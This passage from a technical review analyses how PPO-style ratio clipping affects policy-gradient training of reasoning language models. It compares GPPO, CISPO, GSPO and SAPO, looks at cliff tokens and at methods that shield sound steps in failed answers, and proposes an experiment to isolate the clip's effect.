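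GPPO multiplies each limit by *r*/sg(*r*). This fraction always equals 1, so the value of the objective stays the same, but it has a gradient, ∇log *p*. A clipped token keeps a gradient with the limit as its weight:

$$\text{weight}=\begin{cases}1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } r<1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}\\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}} & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } r>1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

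In the earlier table of multipliers, GPPO with both widths at 0.2 would replace PPO's zeros with 1.2 for correct answers and 0.8 for failed ones, and leave the other values unchanged. The penalty on a token in a failed answer therefore still grows without bound as its ratio rises. Once the ratio falls below 0.8, the token's weight stays at 0.8, which gives the same steep decline as CISPO with a floor. At a ratio of 0.1, this weight is eight times that of the objective without clipping, although Su and colleagues regard it as gentle because it is bounded.

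Su and colleagues compared GPPO, CISPO and GRPO with clip-higher, starting from a model already trained on long worked solutions. CISPO scored notably higher than clip-higher on the 2024 AIME. GPPO beat clip-higher on both the AIME and LiveCodeBench, and was more stable across evaluations than CISPO. All three runs had similar gradient sizes, and none collapsed. Two groups outside MiniMax have now found gains from restoring gradients for clipped tokens.

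The evidence for ranking GPPO above CISPO is weaker. Su and colleagues analyse CISPO with a floor of 1 − ε_low, which MiniMax didn't use. They attribute GPPO's advantage partly to the lower weight it gives tokens in correct answers when those tokens have become less likely, but CISPO without a floor gives them the same weight, *r*. If their CISPO run had the floor, they didn't compare GPPO with the method MiniMax used.

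Klear-Reasoner's final scores don't settle the question, because other parts of its training changed too. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 75.6% to 83.2% during reinforcement learning, with the same limit of 32,000 tokens. But that training also included an extra term that taught the model to imitate its own correct answers, which raised accuracy from 78.1% to 79.4% in a separate 100-step test.

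*CE-GPPO* (2025) controls entropy by restoring the clipped tokens' gradients and scaling them with two coefficients, one for each clipping limit. Setting both to zero gives PPO. Raising the coefficient for clipped tokens in correct answers slows the fall in entropy, while raising the one for clipped tokens in failed answers speeds it up. Both effects agree with Park and colleagues' formula, since restoring a clipped gradient reverses the clip's effect on entropy.

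Anyone who copies the published settings needs to know which limit each coefficient belongs to, because the papers assign β₁ differently. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* gives the tested values as β₁ = 0.5 or 0.75 with β₂ = 1. *CE-GPPO* says β₁ controls the rare tokens of correct answers, but the general form of GPPO in *Klear-Reasoner* attaches it to the lower limit. Under the first reading, these settings favour penalties and reduce entropy, while under the second they favour rewards and help maintain it.

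### Dropping a hundred times more tokens

If losing tokens were the main problem with the clip, a method that loses more of them should do worse. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found the opposite. Their method, GSPO, gives each answer a single ratio, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\ln r_{i,t}\Big)$$

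The clip then keeps or drops the whole answer. Averaging keeps the ratio close to 1, so the limits are also set close to 1, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, these limits correspond to a fall of 26% or a rise of 49% in the probability of the whole answer.

Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GSPO and with GRPO, using four updates per batch. GSPO dropped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but with the same compute it reached better training accuracy and better results on mathematics and programming. They had tuned GRPO's clip widths to 0.2 and 0.27, and changing the widths did not close the gap in dropped tokens.

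Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. However, they used a mixture-of-experts model, which put GRPO at a particular disadvantage. Such a model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks chosen for the same answer had changed, which made the token ratios change sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the researchers stored the old choices and reused them, while GSPO did not need this step. GSPO's advantage may therefore be smaller on models that are not mixtures of experts.

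Even so, the result shows that the number of lost tokens alone does not measure the harm. GSPO drops common and rare tokens together, whereas GRPO's clip selectively drops rare ones. Losing many tokens evenly may do less damage than repeatedly losing a few of the same kind. LGPO supports this, since it stayed stable while leaving out about a quarter of all tokens. GSPO's rule still creates a bias that depends on the sign of the advantage, but the bias applies to whole answers rather than individual tokens. The rule clips correct answers that have become more likely and failed answers that have become less likely.

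Besides changing the clip, CISPO gives large weights to tokens that PPO would clip, and GSPO gives every token in an answer the same weight. Khatri and colleagues found both robust to the methods' clipping settings. However, GSPO's default limits were too narrow for their eight-billion-parameter model, and wider limits of a few thousandths worked as well or better.

### A soft gate in place of a limit

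*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) (SAPO) neither drops a token at a limit nor caps its weight. It fades the gradient out as the ratio moves away from 1. The objective, as *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) writes it, replaces the ratio with

$$f(r)=\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(r-1)\big)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and τ is a temperature that sets how quickly the gradient fades. Differentiating gives a multiplier of 4*r*σ(1 − σ) on *A* ∇log *p*, which equals 1 when the ratio is 1.

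| Ratio | SAPO, τ = 1 | SAPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.35 | almost 0 |

SAPO's gate has the same shape for rewards and penalties but uses a different temperature for each, so the sign of the advantage still has some effect. The gate also weakens updates that PPO does not clip, including penalties on tokens whose probability has risen.

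SAPO's temperature determines whether it keeps the clipped tokens. At a temperature of 1, SAPO is close to CISPO for moderate ratios. At 10, it nearly discards any token whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction, as ABC-GRPO does. *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) found that performance was highly sensitive to the temperature. The best of the other gate shapes it tested outperformed the sigmoid on AIME and GSM8K, but not clearly on MATH-500.

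## What clipping does to useful steps in failed answers

Haolin Liu, Dian Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 failed answers from training and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake. On average, the steps before the first mistake made up 34% of the answer. GRPO penalises these steps along with the mistake, with or without clipping. Clipping then increases or reduces the penalty on a step, depending on whether correct answers in the same group contain the same step.

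### Steps that correct and failed answers share

If all eight answers in the earlier group begin with the same sound step, the two correct answers, at +1.73 each, push its tokens up by a total of 3.46, and the six failed ones, at −0.58 each, push them down by the same amount. The pushes should cancel, because a step that every answer contains cannot explain why some of them succeeded.

As in the earlier example of a shared opening, all copies have the same ratio, and the clip drops those on one side once it is out of range. With both clip widths at 0.2, the totals are:

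| Ratio | Push from correct answers | Push from failed answers | Total under GRPO | Total under CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | +2.60 | 0 | +2.60 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.46 | −3.46 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0 | −4.33 | −4.33 | 0 |

CISPO's equal weights preserve the cancellation, while GRPO's clip leaves a push back towards the old probability.

The size of that push depends on how many answers are correct. If a share *q* of *G* answers is correct, there are *Gq* positive copies, each with advantage √((1 − *q*)/*q*), and the push left after clipping is

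$$\pm\, r\,G\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

with a minus sign above the upper limit and a plus sign below the lower one. For eight answers at a ratio of 1.25, it is −3.31 when one answer is correct and −5.00 when four are.

This calculation assumes that all the copies are in the same update, that the text before the step is identical in every answer, and that every token counts equally. The last assumption fails in the original GRPO, which averages over the tokens within each answer. If the failed answers were twice as long as the successful ones, their copies would count half as much, and the total would be positive even without clipping.

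When training passes over the same answers several times, the distortion is self-limiting. The push of −4.33 lowers the ratio, and once the ratio falls back below 1.2, the positive copies contribute to the gradient again and the pushes cancel. When each answer gets only one update per batch, the step receives only the one-sided push from that group.

The upper-limit case also can't happen to near-certain tokens, because a token can reach a ratio of 1.25 only if its old probability was 0.8 or less. Steps shared by a whole group of answers tend to consist of these near-certain tokens. If eight answers arrive at the same point, the chance that all of them continue with a token of probability 0.8 is 0.8⁸, or 17%, and for a token at 0.5 it is 0.4%. Only the lower limit can clip near-certain tokens, and there the clip leaves an upward push. The harmful reversal is more likely for a moderately probable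 step that some of the answers share. If both correct answers and a single failed one contain it, the total at a ratio of 1.25 should be +3.61, but the clip makes it −0.72.

Shared text also appears mostly near the start of answers, because the wording soon diverges. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report an extreme example in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They trained models with GRPO to answer questions by repeatedly calling a search engine, and each round of output had to begin with a fixed marker that opens the model's reasoning. The two main pieces of this marker were clipped 5,486 and 5,433 times, while the next most clipped token was clipped 102 times. The two pieces accounted for about 98% of all clips among the twenty most clipped tokens.

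The marker appears in both correct and failed answers. Wu and colleagues attribute its clipping to the conflicting updates it receives, which made its probability fluctuate. When they placed the marker in the prompt so that training no longer updated it, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average F1 score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 52.6. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. The new run completed all 205 training steps, whereas the original had collapsed at step 58.

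This result shows that conflicting updates to a shared token can be harmful, but it doesn't show that clipping made them harmful. Taking the marker out of training removed both the ordinary noise in its updates and the clipping bias. Wu and colleagues also don't separate clips at the upper and lower limits, which would have opposite effects on the marker. After the first round, the marker follows different search results in each answer, so its copies no longer share a context and the exact cancellation above no longer applies.

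### Steps that appear only in failed answers

A sound step that appears only in failed answers gets no positive advantage from a successful answer in its group to offset the penalty. Each occurrence gets an advantage of −√(*q*/(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the fraction of the group's answers that succeed, so the penalty is larger when more of the other answers succeed.

Suppose a token in such a step had probability 0.30 when the model wrote the answers. With a lower width of 0.2, penalties stop once the probability falls below 0.24. The limit then resets for the next batch, so after *n* batches that each end at the limit, the probability is

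$$0.30 \times 0.8^{n}$$

which is 0.10 after five batches and 0.03 after ten.

This penalty comes from giving the whole answer one advantage, not from the clip. The lower clip only limits how far the penalty can reduce the token's probability in one batch, and CISPO without a floor removes that limit. With the same step size and 16 penalties as in the earlier calculation, the token's probability ends at 0.23 under PPO, 0.08 under CISPO without a floor, and 0.03 under CISPO with a floor of 0.8.

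Whether the original penalty is a mistake depends on how we define a good step. A step can be mathematically valid and still lower the model's chance of success. Suppose a substitution leads to the right answer 5% of the time, because the model usually gets the algebra that follows wrong, while a plainer method works 40% of the time. On average, the policy gradient correctly penalises the substitution, because doing so raises accuracy now. The penalty hurts accuracy later if the model would have learned the algebra but has stopped trying the substitution.

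Removing the lower limit can also destabilise training. CISPO collapsed in Qi and colleagues' test on 1,460 solvable problems, and did so earlier than the same objective without its cap on the weights. It also collapsed in one of their larger comparisons, which used a 30-billion-parameter model. They suggest that heavily penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability can damage the model's existing knowledge. The lower clip may therefore help keep training stable even when the steps it protects have little value.

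### Where the stopped penalties fall

The lower clip helps when it stops penalties on tokens that improve the model's chances, and gets in the way when it stops penalties on tokens that reduce them. In principle, this is measurable. Let *V_t* be the chance that the model reaches the right answer if it continues from just after token *t*. The change from *V*_{t−1} to *V_t* is what that token contributed. A failed answer of *T* tokens starts at *V*₀ and ends at zero, so its contributions add up to

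$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(V_t - V_{t-1}) = -V_0$$

On a question that the model solves 25% of the time, the tokens of a failed answer together lower the probability of success by 0.25. Over 1,000 tokens, the average drop is 0.00025 per token. A typical token therefore does almost no harm, and any large losses must come from a few tokens, but GRPO gives all 1,000 the same advantage.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for the tokens responsible for large losses. They took 230 mathematics problems and one answer to each from seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At every token they generated 64 continuations and counted how many reached the right answer. A token counts as a cliff token if the success rate drops by more than

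$$0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_{t-1}(1-\hat p_{t-1})}{64}+\frac{\hat p_t(1-\hat p_t)}{64}}$$

where the two estimates are the success rates before and after the token. The square root is the standard error of the difference, so the rule allows for sampling noise. In practice it requires a drop of at least 0.18. In one answer, the cliff token was a digit. The model was factorising 1,092 and wrote 7 where the correct factor was 3, and most continuations from there ended in a wrong answer.

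The 1,610 answers contained 709 cliff tokens. To check that these tokens matter, Ko and colleagues took failed answers and generated new continuations from just before the first cliff token and from just after it. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from before the token were correct, compared with 23% of those from after it.

These tokens were often not the visible mistakes. In one answer that reached the right result, the success rate fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, but neither token was the arithmetic error that followed. After the model wrote "But wait" and corrected itself, the rate rose to 0.80. Of the 358 answers with a cliff token, 32.4% still reached the right result. Labels based on the first visible error can therefore mark different tokens from labels based on the chance of success, and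 a study of clipping could reach different conclusions depending on which it uses.

Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of cliff tokens were the model's top choice. The table groups cliff tokens by how the model chose them. A near-certain token is a top choice at a position with almost no entropy, where its probability was about 0.99 or more. The last column shows the share of all tokens that were lower-ranked choices.

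| Model | Near-certain top choice | Uncertain top choice | Lower-ranked choice | Lower-ranked share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% | 28.8% | 62.2% | 3.6% |

The clip will rarely stop the penalty on a near-certain cliff token, which is far from the lower limit and has a tiny gradient anyway. Lower-ranked choices are usually unlikely tokens, which reach the limit much sooner. These lower-ranked choices are about six to seventeen times as common among cliff tokens as among all tokens, which suggests that the clip stops some useful penalties.

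Ko and colleagues' training experiment supports this. They applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected text, to single tokens, with the cliff token as the rejected one. Training on lower-ranked or uncertain cliff tokens improved mathematics accuracy more than training on near-certain ones, whose probability moved by at most 0.06 percentage points. Penalising tokens whose probability can change was evidently useful. However, this method has no ratio clip, so the experiment does not show how many such penalties clipping would have stopped.

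Most low-probability tokens are nevertheless harmless. The Llama-3.1-8B answers had about 0.29 lower-ranked cliff tokens each. In a 300-token answer, about 14 tokens are lower-ranked choices, so only about 2% of those are cliffs. Most of the penalties that the lower clip stops would therefore probably have fallen on tokens that hardly affect the result. For these tokens, the clip affects entropy more than credit.

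Some tokens that look harmless may still be valuable over a longer period. In *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model used words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps" during training. Before training, the model sometimes wrote these words where they were unlikely. Under GRPO, it came to write them mainly where it was already confident, so they no longer opened a new line of reasoning. Huang and colleagues attribute this change to excessive penalties in failed answers.

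The Lp-Reg method protects a token in a failed answer if its probability is among the lowest 0.5% or 1% in the batch but more than 0.02 times the probability of the top choice at its position. The second condition is meant to exclude noise. If the top choice has probability 0.60, the cut-off is 0.012, so "perhaps" at 0.02 would pass but an out-of-place word at 0.005 would not. Lp-Reg then removes tokens below the cut-off from the distribution, rescales the rest to sum to 1, and penalises the policy if the probability of any remaining token approaches zero. Without the cut-off, training collapsed. Protecting tokens in correct answers as well slowed learning.

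The next table shows the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The clip should be idle in the runs with one update per batch.

| Model | Updates per batch | GRPO (%) | Lp-Reg (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 1 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 8 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 | 48.6 | 52.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8 | 47.3 | 50.6 | 3.3 |

The shield helped by several points even where clipping was inactive, so clipping does not cause the penalties that the shield counteracts. If the shield mainly made up for clipping, it should help more with eight updates. It did for the 14-billion-parameter model but not for the larger one. The scores are also each method's best at any time during training, which inflates the scores of methods whose results fluctuate.

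Lp-Reg also drops the lower clip. Huang and colleagues say this avoids clipping exploratory tokens, but GRPO's lower clip stops only penalties. Dropping it exposes exploratory tokens in failed answers to more suppression, which the shield must then counteract. The runs with eight updates per batch combine the shield with the dropped clip, so the effect of each can't be isolated from those runs.

The most direct evidence on the lower clip comes from Qi and colleagues, who removed only that limit for rare tokens and saw faster early learning. If the clip had mainly been protecting useful steps, removing it would probably have slowed learning. The penalties it had blocked therefore seem to have been helpful on balance early in training, though removing the limit also caused the later entropy collapse. The frequency lists for failed answers compiled by Qi and colleagues and by Zheng Liu and colleagues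 don't show which penalties helped, because a word like "However" can introduce a correction or a wrong turn.

Liu and Chen worry more about sound steps at high ratios, where the penalty grows without limit. They argue that this penalty suppresses valid reasoning and leaves the model with fewer ways to solve a problem. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts from 53.3% to 49.7%, while their own method raised it to 55.3%. The drop under GRPO came entirely from four of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME. Liu and Chen also did not label the steps, so the link to sound reasoning remains a conjecture.

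### Methods that shield sound steps

Three groups have changed the advantages to try to avoid penalizing the sound part of a failed answer. They differ mainly in how they decide which part is sound.

Haolin Liu and colleagues use a process reward model, a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps, only to locate the first mistake. Their method, VPPO, adds a partial reward α at the end of the correct steps before that mistake, or at an earlier point within them, so that the reward applies to every token up to that point. They don't divide by the standard deviation. To test whether correct beginnings are useful, they sampled 32 answers to each of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME, cut off the failed ones at the first mistake, and sampled 32 continuations from each. For eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 attempts, at least one of these beginnings led to a correct answer.

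That test gave the beginnings of failed answers an advantage, because 32 continuations of each of 32 failed answers allowed up to 1,024 new attempts per problem, compared with 32 originally. The model might also have solved some of the eight problems with 1,024 fresh answers.

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger language model as a teacher. The teacher first solves the problem. If its solution is correct, it marks the first mistake in each failed answer. If not, training on that group falls back to ordinary GRPO. The paper compares teachers' marks with human ones on 50 failed answers. When the teachers had a correct reference solution, the best one placed the mistake within one sentence of the human mark 80% of the time. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B, did so 57% and 52% of the time. Many of their training labels would therefore have been off by several sentences.

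Wu and colleagues judge a search step by the documents it retrieves. Their method, CalibAdv, collects every document retrieved while producing a correct answer to the question. If a share *c* of a step's documents is in this collection, the step's negative advantage *A* becomes *A*(1 − *c*), so a step that retrieved only such documents is not penalised. By this measure, 43.97% of the steps penalised in a seven-billion-parameter model were probably correct.

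The label mostly matches ratings of whether a step was helpful. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated 83% of steps with *c* = 1 as helpful, compared with 17% of those with *c* = 0. The researchers themselves rated 89% of steps with *c* = 1 as helpful. However, the label counts a sound step as wrong if it finds documents that no correct answer retrieved, so CalibAdv does little for sound steps that appear only in failed answers.

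The next table shows how differently the methods treat the same group of eight answers. Two answers are correct, all have the same length, and the first third of each failed answer is sound. The VPPO row uses an illustrative value of α = 0.5. The CalibAdv row uses *c* = 1 for the sound part and 0 for the rest, and leaves out a separate adjustment to the final answer.

| Method | Correct answers | Sound part of failed answers | Rest of failed answers |
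|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| VPPO | +0.63 | +0.13 | −0.38 |
| Cliff | +1.59 | −0.14 | −0.72 |
| CalibAdv | +1.73 | 0 | −0.58 |

In this example, Cliff still gives the sound part a slightly negative advantage, although Han and colleagues describe the method as giving it a positive one. Their preferred setting starts the sound part at an advantage of zero, then subtracts the average over all tokens. That average is positive here because the sound part no longer adds penalties to it. If the failed answers were four times as long as the correct ones, the average would be negative and the sound part would get an advantage of about +0.22.

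All three groups report gains. VPPO outperformed both whole-answer rewards and earlier methods that use a process reward model, on single and repeated attempts. Cliff beat GRPO by 7% across 12 combinations of models and tasks. It also beat, in every setting, a control in which the teacher judged each answer as a whole, so locating the mistake helped beyond having the teacher's verdict.

Most of CalibAdv's gain over GRPO came from changes that don't require knowing which steps were correct. GRPO averaged 49.2 and the full method 56.7. In a control, Wu and colleagues halved all negative advantages on search steps, whether or not the steps were correct, and the model still averaged 55.1. Knowing which steps were correct therefore added 1.6 points. The other 5.9 came from changes such as weaker penalties and moving the marker into the prompt.

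None of these gains can be attributed to clipping, because the three methods change the advantages and keep PPO's clip. The same changes would alter training even if every ratio were 1 and nothing were clipped. VPPO can also learn from a group in which all answers are wrong, whereas GRPO learns nothing from such a group, with or without clipping. Any gain from these groups can therefore only come from the added reward.

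However, changing the advantages also changes what the clip does. When VPPO gives the sound part of an answer a positive advantage, the upper limit applies to it instead of the lower one. If all eight answers share a sound opening, every copy has a positive advantage, so at a ratio of 1.25 the clip stops them all and the total is zero. The total was −4.33 under GRPO and would be −1.08 under Cliff. Part of the reported gains could therefore come from a smaller clipping bias, but comparing each method only with GRPO cannot separate that part from the direct benefit of better credit.

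### An experiment that would isolate the clip

None of these studies matches individual clipped tokens with labels for the steps they belong to. Wu and colleagues had a list of clipped tokens and a way to label steps, but did not combine them. Qi and colleagues switched off each limit in turn, but had no step labels. Combining the two approaches would show whether clipping protects sound steps or mistaken ones.

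The first part would measure an ordinary GRPO run with several updates per batch. For every token in a failed answer, the training program would record the old probability, the ratio, the advantage and whether the lower clip blocked its update. It would also record whether a correct answer in the group contained the same token after the same text, since clipping affects shared and unshared steps differently. People or a tested teacher model would then mark the first mistake in each failed answer.

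Rare tokens are more likely to be clipped wherever they occur, so simply counting the clipped tokens before the first mistake would be misleading. A better test compares clipped tokens with unclipped ones that have similar entropy and a similar probability under the old policy. If the clipped tokens come before the first mistake more often than the unclipped ones do, the lower clip is protecting sound steps more than their rarity alone would explain.

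Marking mistakes doesn't show whether a valid step helped the model, so the experiment should also estimate each clipped token's effect on the chance of success. This takes much less compute than Ko and colleagues' full analysis, which used 4,047 GPU-hours, because it needs continuations only from just before and just after each clipped token. With 64 continuations from each point, the estimate for one token has a standard error of up to 0.09. Averaging over 1,000 independent tokens reduces the error to about 0.003. If clipping stops one token in a thousand, 1,000 failed answers of 1,000 tokens each would supply about that many clipped tokens. Testing them would take 128,000 continuations, about as many as the answers in 62 batches of 128 prompts with 16 answers each.

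The second part would test cause and effect. Starting from one saved training state, as Park and colleagues did for entropy, researchers would make the same update with both clipping limits, only the upper, only the lower, and neither. They would measure how the probabilities of the labelled steps changed and whether the model solved more or fewer problems. The saved state must come from partway through a batch, because every ratio is 1 before the first update and clipping would have no effect.

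Two more versions would apply the lower clip to only part of each failed answer, either before the first mistake or from the mistake onwards. If the clip helps because it protects sound steps, applying it only before the mistake should preserve most of its benefit. If it helps because it prevents large drops in probability anywhere, training should become unstable under that version, as it did when Qi and colleagues removed the clip. Instability would not show up in a single update, so both versions would need full training runs, each with several random seeds.
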